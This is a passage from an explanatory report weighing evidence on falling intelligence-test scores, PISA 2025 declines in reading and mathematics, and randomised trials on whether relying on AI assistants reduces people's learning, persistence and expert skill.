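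The trend seems to depend on both age and ability. Platt and colleagues (2019), whose results Winter and colleagues report, studied more than 10,000 American adolescents who solved visual reasoning puzzles, comparing tests from 1988–89 with tests from 2001–04. The overall average was stable, but scores rose by about 2.3 points a decade among 13-year-olds and fell by 1.7 among 18-year-olds. They also rose by 3.5 points a decade among people with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. If this pattern is real, the stable average hid a growing gap between the most and least able.

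Vocabulary is a clearer case of decline. Dworak and colleagues cite a study by Jean Twenge and colleagues (2019), which found that American adults' vocabulary scores fell between 1974 and 2016 at every level of education. Adjusted for education, age and year of birth, the fall was 0.08 standard deviations, or 1.2 IQ points, a decade. It affected people of all ages alike, so it does not show that a new generation is less able than its parents. Vocabulary tests also go out of date especially quickly, as the example of "counterpane" showed.

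Two studies from German-speaking countries give opposite results. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores rose in Austria between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened, which would fit the idea that people are becoming more specialised. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a fall in fluid intelligence. This result is harder to dismiss than most because the samples represented the student population and the test was measurement-invariant, so neither the use of volunteers nor outdated questions can easily explain the fall. However, the later students had lived through the pandemic, so the result may be weak evidence about a trend that began in the 1990s.

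In a conference abstract, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a University of Vienna team pooled more than 3,000 changes in test scores from 1909 to 2025, based on over two million people, and sorted them into more than 30 kinds of ability. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.1 IQ points a decade to a gain of 3.0, depending on the ability. This suggests that a single figure for the change in "IQ" combines trends that move in opposite directions. But the figures cover more than a century, so they don't show how many abilities have declined since the 1990s. The team also found that many of the tests had not measured quite the same thing over time, which limits what anyone can conclude from the changes.

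### What comparing brothers can show

Average scores can fall because something changes in the lives of people from all kinds of families, such as their schooling, or because a larger share of children come from families whose members score low. Claims about immigration and the birth rates of less able parents belong to the second kind of explanation. Bratsberg and Rogeberg separated the two by comparing Norwegian brothers.

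Suppose that a country has two kinds of family. Sons in the first kind score 110 on average, and sons in the second kind score 90. Among the boys born in 1975, half come from each, so the national average is 100. By 1990, only a quarter of boys come from the first kind, and the national average is

0.25 × 110 + 0.75 × 90 = 95.

The country's average score has fallen five points, but scores within each family have not changed. Older and younger brothers both average 110 in the first kind of family and 90 in the second, so comparing brothers shows no decline.

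Now suppose that the mix of families stays the same but schools get worse, so that boys born in 1990 score five points lower than boys born in 1975, whatever family they come from. The national average again falls from 100 to 95, but now younger brothers score lower than older ones. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two cases by comparing brothers.

The general reason is simple. We can write a man's score as

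score = family level + effect of birth year + individual variation.

The family level includes everything that brothers share, such as their parents' genes, education and country of origin. When we subtract one brother's score from the other's, the family level disappears:

difference between brothers = difference between the effects of their birth years + difference in individual variation.

Full brothers each receive a random half of each parent's genes, so over thousands of pairs, neither the older nor the younger has a genetic advantage on average. The average difference between their scores therefore reflects the effect of being born in one year instead of another. Most brothers are only a few years apart, but researchers can join many short comparisons (1975 with 1978, 1977 with 1981 and so on) into a trend that covers three decades.

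Bratsberg and Rogeberg found that differences within families could account for the whole rise, turning point and decline in Norwegian scores. If a changing mix of families had caused the decline, the trend between brothers would have been flat. Younger brothers may score a little lower than older ones in any period, but a constant disadvantage could not make scores rise before 1975 and fall afterwards.

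This is strong evidence against immigration as the main cause in Norway. *What Causes the Anti-Flynn Effect?* (2018) argues the opposite, using data on many countries. It found larger declines where immigration was higher, and its statistical model accounted for 37.1% of the variation in the results. But countries with more immigration differ from others in many ways, and comparing countries can't hold the family constant as the Norwegian study does. An earlier Danish study by Hegelund and two colleagues also found no sign that immigration had contributed to the decline in Denmark. *What Causes the Anti-Flynn Effect?* also found that scores fell most on tests with weaker ties to general intelligence, which is evidence against a collapse in people's general ability to reason.

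The comparison of brothers doesn't identify the cause of the decline. Bratsberg and Rogeberg say their analysis leaves open what in the environment has changed, and schools, reading, leisure and work are all candidates. The comparison also can't distinguish a loss of ability from an outdated test. If a word goes out of use, a younger brother is less likely to know it than an older one, so scores can fall within the family even if ability hasn't. The Norwegian study shows that the fall didn't come from a change in who was having children, but it doesn't settle whether young Norwegians reason less well, because arithmetic and vocabulary account for a large part of the decline.

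### The claim of genetic decline

In the 1930s, Cattell predicted that average intelligence would fall because less able people would have more children. This view still has supporters, and Dutton and Lynn proposed it as an explanation for the Finnish decline. It holds only if people with low scores do have more children, scores are partly heritable, and the resulting change is fast enough to matter.

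The first requirement does not hold for Norwegian men. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability across 32 birth cohorts* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2023) linked the army's scores to the birth records of 953,692 men born between 1950 and 1981. Low scorers had children earlier, but high scorers eventually had more, mainly because many of the lowest scorers never had children. Among men with at least two children, low scorers were more likely to have another.

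The researchers summarised the pattern by comparing two averages. The first counts each man once, and the second counts him once for each of his children. If a man who scores 110 has three children and a man who scores 90 has one, the first average is 100 and the second is

(3 × 110 + 1 × 90) / 4 = 105.

Norwegian men with higher scores had more children, so counting each man's score once per child raises the average by about 0.5 IQ points. If every child inherited their father's score, the average would rise by about 0.17 points a decade. This pattern stayed much the same in all the cohorts, even as the welfare state grew and families became smaller. A study of Swedish men born from 1951 to 1967 also found that higher scorers had more children.

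These studies leave out women because the armies rarely tested them. Other research found that the link between high scores and small families is stronger among women, so Norwegian women may offset some or all of the men's effect.

In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) used genetic data from Icelanders of both sexes. They calculated a polygenic score for each person, which is a sum of many small genetic differences, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with years of education in earlier studies. Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, those with higher scores had slightly fewer children. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men.

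The average polygenic score therefore declined over time, by about 0.010 standard deviations a decade. People with high scores live longer, so the oldest people still alive to give samples had higher scores than their generation as a whole, which could make the decline look larger than it was. Kong and colleagues checked the decline among people born from 1940 onwards, few of whom had died, and calculated it again from the numbers and timing of births. The two methods gave similar results.

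To express the decline in IQ points, they used 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an IQ test. One standard deviation on the polygenic score went with 3.8 IQ points, so the decline amounts to

0.010 × 3.8 = 0.038 IQ points a decade.

At that rate it would take more than 250 years to lose one point. However, the polygenic score captures only a small part of the genetic influence on education. It explains 3.74% of the differences in schooling between Icelanders, while all genes together may explain around 30%. If the unmeasured genes behave like the measured ones, both the rate of decline and the effect on IQ are larger, and the estimate becomes

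0.038 × 30 / 3.74 = 0.30 IQ points a decade.

The larger figure depends on an assumption about genes that nobody had measured. Even if it is right, the effect is a tenth the size of the Flynn effect and would have lowered the average score by less than half a point between Norwegians born in 1975 and those born in 1990. The genetic trend also can't explain why test scores began to fall when they did, because the polygenic score was already declining when twentieth-century test scores were rising fastest.

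The Icelandic and Norwegian findings conflict less than they seem to. Icelandic men with more schooling did not have fewer children, although men with a higher polygenic score for education did. A man's genes for education and the education he actually gets can affect the size of his family in opposite ways. High scorers on the Norwegian army's test could likewise have more children while some genetic variants that favour schooling slowly became less common.

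Another version of the argument is that harmful mutations are building up because people have children later in life. The earlier Danish study tested this and found no sign that it had contributed to the decline among recent conscripts. It also found no effect of higher birth rates among less able people.

The genetic trend in Iceland may not last either, because it came almost entirely from early parenthood. When Kong and colleagues left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger, the link between the polygenic score and the number of children disappeared. They think the size and even the direction of the trend would change under different social conditions. Fewer births to very young parents, for example, would weaken it.

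## Are people getting worse at reading, mathematics and everyday problem-solving?

Fifteen-year-olds in most rich countries are worse at reading and mathematics than fifteen-year-olds were ten years ago. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for falling intelligence-test scores, because it comes from large national samples and from a test whose makers keep it comparable from one round to the next. Science scores have fallen much less. Results for adults are mixed, and we can't yet tell from the main international surveys whether everyday problem-solving has changed.

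### What PISA measures

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has run the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) since 2000. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test, which covered reading, mathematics and science. Students don't revise for it, and it doesn't affect their grades (Schleicher, *Insights and Interpretations*, 2026). The questions are meant to show whether students can use what they have learned, for example to work out how units relate to price or to find the evidence in a graph.

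The OECD divides each scale into levels. In science, Level 2 begins at 410 points and Level 5 at 633. Students at Level 2 can pick out which evidence in a graph supports a claim and use one simple criterion to judge whether a source is credible. The OECD treats this level as the minimum people need to take part in society, and calls students below it low performers. Top performers, those at Level 5 or above, can find flaws in a study's design and justify a decision when the evidence is uncertain.

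The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that a year of school is worth about 20 points. The estimate comes from countries that changed their test date between rounds. If a country moves the test from spring to autumn, its students are a few months older and have had more lessons, so researchers can estimate how much students learn in that time. The rate varies widely. In reading, students gain about 34 points a year in Scotland but only about 11 in Serbia, so the OECD warns against converting every difference in scores into years of schooling.

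We can also compare PISA points with IQ points. In science, 258 points separate the student at the 90th percentile from the student at the 10th in the average OECD country. On a normal curve that distance is 2.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is

258 / 2.56 = 101 points.

A year of schooling is thus about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be three points on an IQ scale.

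### The 2025 results

The OECD published the PISA results on 8 September 2026. NDTV's *Are Teenagers Becoming Weaker Readers In Digital Age?* reports that the average reading score across OECD members fell from 489 in 2015 to 461. The averages in reading, mathematics and science were all the lowest in PISA's history, although the science average was not significantly below that of 2022.

| OECD average | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
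|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, 2015–2025 | −28 | −22 | −7 |
| Change in score, 2022–2025 | −14 | −9 | No significant change |
| Change in share of low performers, 2015–2025 (percentage points) | +10 | +9 | +3 |
| Change in share of top performers, 2015–2025 (percentage points) | −2 | −2 | No change |

At the usual rate, the fall in reading amounts to nearly a year and a half of school. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, it would be about four points in a decade, faster than the Flynn effect and in the opposite direction. This compares only the size of the changes, since a reading test is not an IQ test.

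The decline began at different times in different subjects. Science scores peaked in 2009 and reading scores in 2012, while mathematics scores stayed near their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026) reports that the reading average fell from 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025. The 2025 figure is higher than the OECD's 461, probably because Internazionale's average covers only the countries with the longest records.

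Press reports also disagree about how many students are low performers in all three subjects. The OECD (2026) puts the share at one in five, up from 16% in 2022, while DW reports 29%. Both figures come from the OECD. Schleicher explains that the 29% includes 15-year-olds whom PISA does not cover, such as those who have left school, and the OECD assumes that all of them would score below Level 2. If *c* is the share of 15-year-olds whom PISA covers, then

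0.20 × *c* + 1 × (1 − *c*) = 0.29,

which gives a *c* of about 0.89. The figures are therefore consistent if PISA covers roughly nine in ten. One in five is the right figure for students who could have been chosen for the test, and it requires no guess about the others. On either measure, the share rose by four percentage points in three years.

Scores have fallen most among the weakest students. In science, the average decline over the decade came entirely from low achievers, while the scores of high achievers did not change. In reading and mathematics both groups declined, but low achievers declined more. Between 2022 and 2025, however, reading scores fell by 20 points among students from better-off homes and by only 4 among disadvantaged students. These findings are compatible because many weak readers come from better-off homes. In science, for instance, family background accounts for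 only 12% of the differences in scores between students in the same country.

Trends also differ greatly between countries. Over the decade, reading scores trended down by 64 points in Iceland and 55 in Finland, but by only 7 in Japan and 3 in Singapore. They trended up by 14 points in Taiwan and 34 in Türkiye. Türkiye, the Slovak Republic, Montenegro, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reduced their share of low performers in science and increased their share of top performers. The United Kingdom gained 12 points in science between 2022 and 2025, while its reading score held steady.

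Outside the OECD, some declines may reflect better access to school. Cambodia, Morocco and Paraguay, among others, now keep many more poor and rural children in school until 15, so the test now includes students whom earlier rounds would have missed. The OECD considers this a likely reason for lower averages in several of these countries. Better access to school can't explain the decline in rich countries, where most 15-year-olds were already at school.

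### Hasty readers

The PISA reading test begins with simple written statements that measure how quickly and accurately students read. The OECD calls students who answer these quickly but wrongly "hasty readers". Their share rose from 6.6% in 2018 to 11.4% in 2025 across 35 OECD countries, according to NDTV, and the OECD's chapter gives nearly the same figures. The OECD's summary page, *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, gives 9% for 2025. By either figure the share rose considerably, while the share of accurate and fluent readers fell by about seven percentage points.

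Hasty answers also became more common in the rest of the reading test, and students reached more of the questions. Students may be trying less hard on a test that has no consequences for them. In most countries, they reported putting less effort into PISA in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. If they are trying less hard, part of the decline would reflect their attitude to the test rather than how well they can read.

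The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* provides some evidence that students have not become less able to keep going through a long test. PISA randomly assigns students to take reading in the first or second hour. Those who take it second score more than 10 points lower on average, presumably because many are tired. If students' stamina had declined, this gap should have grown since 2018. It did not, and in most countries scores fell more among students who took reading first.

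The OECD also looked for careless answers in the student questionnaire. One set of statements includes some about being lonely and others about finding friends easily, so a student who ticks the same box for every statement is probably not reading them. Slightly fewer students did this in 2025 than in 2018.

The science results are further evidence against a general loss of effort. Students took the science and reading tests in the same sitting, yet the average science score hardly changed between 2022 and 2025 while reading fell by 14 points. A student who no longer cared about the test would probably do worse at both. Lower effort may still explain some of the fall in reading, especially on long passages, which take more patience than a short science question.

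Success rates fell most on questions with long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, they also fell more on questions that required students to evaluate a text or combine several sources than on those that required them to find a single fact. The OECD's summary emphasises the loss of these critical skills, but its detailed analysis finds that the decline from 2018 to 2025 was more even across question types, although text length remained a major factor.

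### American results

The United States has its own national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). In results published in September 2025, students in their last year of high school had record low scores in reading and mathematics, and eighth graders' science scores had fallen significantly, according to *U.S. students decline in math, reading echoes literacy concerns in the Philippines* (2025), an Associated Press report in the Daily Tribune. Matthew Soldner, who then ran the agency that publishes the results, said the lowest performers' scores were also at historic lows.

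American reading scores also fell in PISA, by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, though the 2025 American sample did not meet all of the OECD's standards. Mathematics scores did not change significantly, but they had fallen by 13 points in the previous round, as K-12 Dive reports. Science scores were also stable, unlike eighth graders' scores in NAEP. The two tests cover different ages, years and questions, so their results need not agree.

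The US education secretary, Linda McMahon, described the latest decline as a loss of seven months of learning. This matches the usual conversion for reading, since 14 points is seven-tenths of a school year, or seven months of a ten-month year. But the OECD estimates that American students gain only about 12 points a year in reading. At that rate they have lost

14 / 12 = 1.2 years.

The estimate of 12 points is itself uncertain by several points, so neither conversion is reliable enough to quote in months.

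American students still scored above the OECD average in reading and science. But the gap between their high and low achievers in science was over 290 points, one of the two largest in the OECD.

### Adults and everyday problem-solving

The OECD tests people aged 16 to 65 in its Survey of Adult Skills, which it ran in 2011–12 and again in 2023. Between the two rounds, average literacy rose only in Finland and Denmark and stagnated or fell in the other countries. Numeracy trends were somewhat better. The 2023 round also introduced a test of adaptive problem-solving, in which people have to change their approach as a situation changes. There are no earlier results to show whether this skill has risen or fallen.

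A national average can fall because people have lost skills but also, as with intelligence tests, because the population has aged or its make-up has changed. If recent immigrants rose from 5% to 10% of adults and scored 60 points below everyone else because they were still learning the test's language, the average would fall by 3 points even if nobody read worse than before. The second round also used tablets, which may suit some people better than others. Adults, like students, have nothing to gain from a high score, so a change in effort or in who agrees to take part could also affect the results.

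Following one generation avoids some of these problems. The OECD compared people who were 15 in 2009 with samples of the same generation in the two adult surveys, leaving out immigrants who arrived at 15 or later. In many countries, including Japan, Germany, England and the Nordic countries, literacy was higher at around 30 than at 15. In Hungary, Korea, Lithuania, New Zealand and the Slovak Republic, it rose after 15 but had returned to about its original level or lower by 30. Chile, Israel, Italy and Spain showed no significant overall change. The comparison is rough because it converts scores from one test to the scale of another.

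People can therefore become better readers after they leave school, and can also lose what they gained. Adult scores may take decades to reflect a decline in schools. In Finland, adults improved between the two surveys while 15-year-olds were scoring lower than earlier students had. Most Finnish adults left school before the worst of that decline, and students who were 15 in 2025 won't turn 30 until about 2040.

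PISA 2025 included a new test of computational problem-solving. Students used programming and modelling tools to run experiments and build simple programs, and could learn from feedback as they went. Almost two-thirds of students in OECD countries reached the level at which the OECD expects them to progress quickly. This is encouraging, but there is no earlier round to compare it with.

### Possible causes

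The pandemic can't be the main reason that reading declined, because scores had been falling since about 2012. It is a better explanation for mathematics, where scores were stable until 2018 and then fell sharply. The OECD compares the length of school closures in 2020 with changes in reading scores between 2022 and 2025. Schools in Colombia and Costa Rica closed for around 20 weeks, and scores fell by 9 points in Colombia but did not change significantly in Costa Rica. Sweden kept its schools open during those months, and its scores fell by 21 points. However, this comparison is little help in measuring any immediate damage from the closures, which should already have appeared in the 2022 results.

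The pandemic may have done more lasting harm by changing habits. Among fourth graders in OECD countries, the share who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. The students who took PISA in 2025 were about 10 or 11 when the pandemic began, the age when children usually move from learning the basics to reading harder texts.

Screens and a loss of interest in books fit the timing of the reading decline better. Students enjoyed reading less in 2018 than in 2009, and more of them said they read only when they have to. The share who spent over an hour a day on social networks or video games grew between 2022 and 2025. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said that more screen time and less reading for pleasure had "gone hand in hand" with weaker results. Teenagers who spend their evenings on short posts plausibly get less practice with long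 texts.

But this evidence is only a correlation. Students who read books on paper score higher, but good readers are also more likely to choose to read books. Teenagers in Japan and Singapore have phones too, and their reading scores have fallen much less than those in Finland and Iceland. If phones are a major cause, their effect must depend heavily on how schools and families handle them. A trial that limited phone use in randomly chosen schools and tested reading after several years would provide much better evidence.

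Teaching conditions have also worsened. Teachers in lower secondary schools spent 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018. If students learn in proportion to teaching time, losing another 3% of class time over three years costs about

3 × 0.03 × 20 = 2 PISA points.

This is small compared with a 28-point fall, although noise and interruptions may harm learning beyond the minutes lost. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, also blames a teacher shortage and excessive use of AI in *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026). As a union body, it has an interest in the argument about shortages. Chatbots can't have caused the decline, because it began a decade before students had them.

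Reading declined more in countries where more students reported that others had threatened them (a correlation of −0.63) and less in countries where more students described themselves as curious (0.54). Both correlations are between country-level changes, and many other things changed at the same time. A changing student population is a less likely explanation, because the OECD found that it did not account for the overall decline. The OECD also checked whether the test had changed and concluded that the fall was unlikely to be a measurement error. It favours a combination of small causes, which is reasonable but hard to disprove.

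### Horvath and Burn-Murdoch

Jared Cooney Horvath told the US Senate that literacy and numeracy had declined over two decades. The latest PISA results, published eight months later, support him on literacy and, for recent years, on numeracy. The decline in mathematics was less steady than his description suggests, because scores barely moved for the first 15 years after 2003. The evidence for his claim about attention is weaker. Students have more trouble with long texts, but they don't tire faster during the test than they did in 2018.

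His claim that "our kids are less cognitively capable than we were at their age" goes well beyond these data. The first students to take PISA were 15 in 2000 and are now in their early forties, so the test can't compare today's children with most senators, who are older. A 65-year-old senator was 15 in the mid-1970s, and American children's scores on intelligence tests kept rising for decades after that.

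John Burn-Murdoch drew on PISA and the adult survey in his 2025 Financial Times column. PISA's 2025 round has confirmed the trend he described in reading and mathematics. The decline is largest in rich countries, though his title asked whether "humans" had passed peak brain power. Outside the OECD, reading scores fell by 16 points over the decade and mathematics scores by 8, while science scores held steady.

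He suggested that people may still have the capacity to think but use it less. The rise in hasty reading fits this idea, since a student who rushes through a simple sentence may be able to understand it at a slower pace. The results on tiredness fit it less well, because a general unwillingness to concentrate should have made scores fall further in the second hour. Researchers could test the idea directly by paying some students for correct answers and seeing how much of the decline disappeared.

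### Reading and reasoning

Reading and mathematics scores can fall because students have had less practice or worse teaching. Lower scores do not necessarily mean that students have become less able to draw sound conclusions from information they understand.

PISA's science test is its closest measure of reasoning with evidence. Students have to judge whether data support a claim, find flaws in an experiment and choose between explanations. If a general loss of reasoning ability had caused the fall in reading, science scores should have fallen by a similar amount, because reading and science scores are closely correlated (0.87 among students in the same country). Over the decade, science fell by only a quarter as much as reading, and the best students' science scores did not fall at all. This is good evidence against a general collapse in reasoning, but the weakest students may still have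 lost some ability, since their science scores are the lowest since PISA began measuring them in 2006.

PISA also surveyed students, and only 46% said both that they check whether a source is credible and that they trust scientific evidence more than common sense. Answers from a single year can't show a decline, and students may not do what they say they do.

Weaker reading can still lead to worse conclusions, because people have to understand information before they can reason about it. A student who gives up on a three-page leaflet about a vaccine may follow its argument easily when a doctor explains it aloud. But if he has only the leaflet, he will have to decide about the vaccine without understanding the argument.

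## Is using AI making people reason less well?

Several randomised trials have found that people who have AI do their work for them learn less than people who do it themselves. Weaker evidence suggests that experts can also lose skills they already have. Nobody has shown that using AI lowers a person's underlying reasoning ability, but the studies so far have been too short to rule it out.

### Four possible effects

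AI can improve people's work while they use it and still leave them worse off afterwards. A student who copies its answers may learn less, and a doctor who relies on an AI tool may lose a skill she already had. People who leave enough of their thinking to AI might even become worse at reasoning in general, including about things they never ask AI about.

Researchers can't always distinguish these effects with a single test at the end of a study. Suppose two students both score 40% on an algebra test in September. One practises alone and scores 60% in December. The other copies her homework from a chatbot and scores 50%. She has learned less than her classmate but has still improved. If she had started at 60% and dropped to 50%, she would have lost some of her skill at algebra. To show that her underlying ability had declined, researchers would also have to find that she did worse on problems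 unrelated to algebra.

### Learning with AI

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) discusses a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One group practised new mathematics without AI. Another had an ordinary chatbot that would solve the problems, and the rest had a tutor version that probed what they knew and gave hints instead of answers. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. The researchers then tested everyone without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

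Students who used the tutor did more than twice as well during practice but ended up knowing no more than students who had practised without AI. The hints only prevented the harm. An OECD report appears to repeat the 17% figure and mentions comparable results from Canada, France, Sweden and the Netherlands, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*.

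Adults at work can also learn less with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. The engineers then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though press accounts call it "17% lower". The engineers with AI did not finish significantly faster.

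Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In this trial *d* was 0.74, equivalent to 11 points on an IQ scale. But with 26 people in each group, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(2 / 26) = 0.54,

so the true effect could be anywhere from 0.2, which is small, to 1.3, which is enormous. Commercial bias is unlikely to explain the result, because Anthropic, the company behind the trial, sells AI coding tools itself.

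How the engineers used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who let it write their code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026). However, the engineers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. Each group can also only have included a handful of people.

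AI summaries can have a similar effect on general knowledge. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025) in which people read up on a topic with Google or a chatbot, then wrote advice for a friend without help. The chatbot users spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter and varied less from person to person, and readers found it less helpful. The Google users had to open several pages and put the information together themselves, which is tedious but helps people remember it.

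Two studies of programmers distinguish AI that replaces practice from AI that adds to it. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) reports that students learned less when they used chatbots as a substitute for their own work. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) searched competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI use, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among newer competitors who had reached a major student contest, those whose records had shifted most towards this pattern tended to perform better when working without AI. This does not mean that AI made them better, because they had to qualify for the contest on their own skill, and programmers who had let AI do their practice would probably have failed to qualify and so been missing from this group.

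### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), the study that the South China Morning Post covered, also examines what happens when people lose AI help. It reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online.

The first experiment had 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and getting harder. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it the problems and solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem, wrong answers carried no penalty, and everyone received the same pay.

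The second experiment repeated this with new participants and added a short test at the start. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test, with five questions for practice and three for the final test. Participants generally did better while they had the AI, but worse than the control group once it was gone:

| Final test | People analysed | Correct: AI group | Correct: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control | Cohen's *d* (correct answers) |
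|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, reasoning that they couldn't do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could copy the AI's answers and stay in. Together with a failed attention check, which also led to exclusion, this rule removed 26% of the control group (43 of 163) but only 3% of the AI group (6 of 191). So the control group had lost most of its weakest members before the two groups were compared.

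Liu and colleagues point out this flaw, and they designed the second experiment to fix it by excluding people based on the opening test, which everyone took without AI. The exclusion rates were then almost equal, and the effect fell to less than half its earlier size. The second experiment was also the largest, so it gives the best estimate for fractions, a gap of six percentage points, or about one problem in 17. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in that experiment.

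In each experiment, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in correct answers. If people could have solved the problems they skipped, up to half of the gap came from unwillingness to try rather than poorer skill. Someone who has just been copying answers for a flat fee has little reason to start working hard on the last three questions.

Participants in the second experiment also said how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the final problems and skip 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so we can't conclude from this difference that people should ask for hints. The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, although neither group had help. Those participants must have been more able or more motivated from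 the start, even though the opening test of three easy problems found no significant differences. The people who asked for hints may have been stronger too, yet they did no better than the control group.

Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour, and participants faced the final problems as soon as they lost access to the AI, so we don't know whether the effect would last until the next day. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, making ordinary effort feel excessive. If so, the effect could build up with daily use, or people could readjust after a few minutes of working alone. They cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates retained less after using ChatGPT for coursework. That trial is better evidence of lasting harm, but it concerns what students had learned rather than their willingness to persist.

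### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to point out suspicious growths. According to Cash and colleagues, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool arrived. In the next three months, they had the tool for only some patients, and they found adenomas in 22.4% of those they examined without it.

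This is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the cases they would previously have caught. There were 795 patients in the first period and 648 in the second, so the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) = 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but its true size could be anything from 1.5 to 10.5 points.

The study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them, such as how many adenomas the patients had or how busy the doctors were. Comparing the results with those from similar clinics that had not yet bought the tool would have helped to check this. It's also unclear whether the doctors became worse at recognising adenomas or had got used to the tool's help and looked less carefully without it. Three months is a short time to forget a skill that takes years to learn, so carelessness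 seems at least as likely. Patients are worse off in either case, but carelessness should be easier to correct.

### Thinking less while using AI

Other studies observe people while they still have the AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents. If it costs *x*, then

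*x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10,

so the ball costs 5 cents.

Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It was more common among people who trusted AI and those who didn't enjoy effortful thinking. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results but did not eliminate cognitive surrender.

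These figures also show why people might reasonably rely on a chatbot. Suppose that it is right with probability *p* and that people go on trusting it to the same extent. They break even when

25 × *p* − 15 × (1 − *p*) = 0,

which gives a *p* of 0.375. If the chatbot answers more than 38% of such puzzles correctly, its users score higher on average than people without it, and current systems do far better than that on short puzzles. The trouble comes when the AI is wrong about something important and the user can't tell. Shaw and Nave did not test people after taking the chatbot away, so their experiments don't show that anyone's own reasoning got worse.

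The theory goes further than the experiments. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), it describes AI as a third mode of human thought, as influential today as intuition and deliberation. The experimental results can be explained without this theory, because people also copy answers from a friend who seems confident.

A preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), prompted many of the headlines about AI and the brain. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting from essays they had just handed in. But someone who lets a chatbot write an essay is doing less of the work, so we should expect less brain activity. The recordings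 would suggest lasting harm only if the difference persisted when people wrote without AI. The researchers tested this in a final session, where people switched between ChatGPT and no tool, but only 18 people took part, which is too few to support claims about what ChatGPT does to the brain.

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 office workers and other professionals who used AI at work (Lee and colleagues, 2025). People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relies on workers' own accounts of their effort. A person who saves an hour with AI will naturally report less effort, even if she spends the hour thinking about something harder. Workers may also be poor judges of how critically they think. A separate study of 666 people found that heavy users of AI tools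 had lower scores for critical thinking, but it also used a self-assessment scale, so it has the same weakness.

### Could AI weaken underlying ability?

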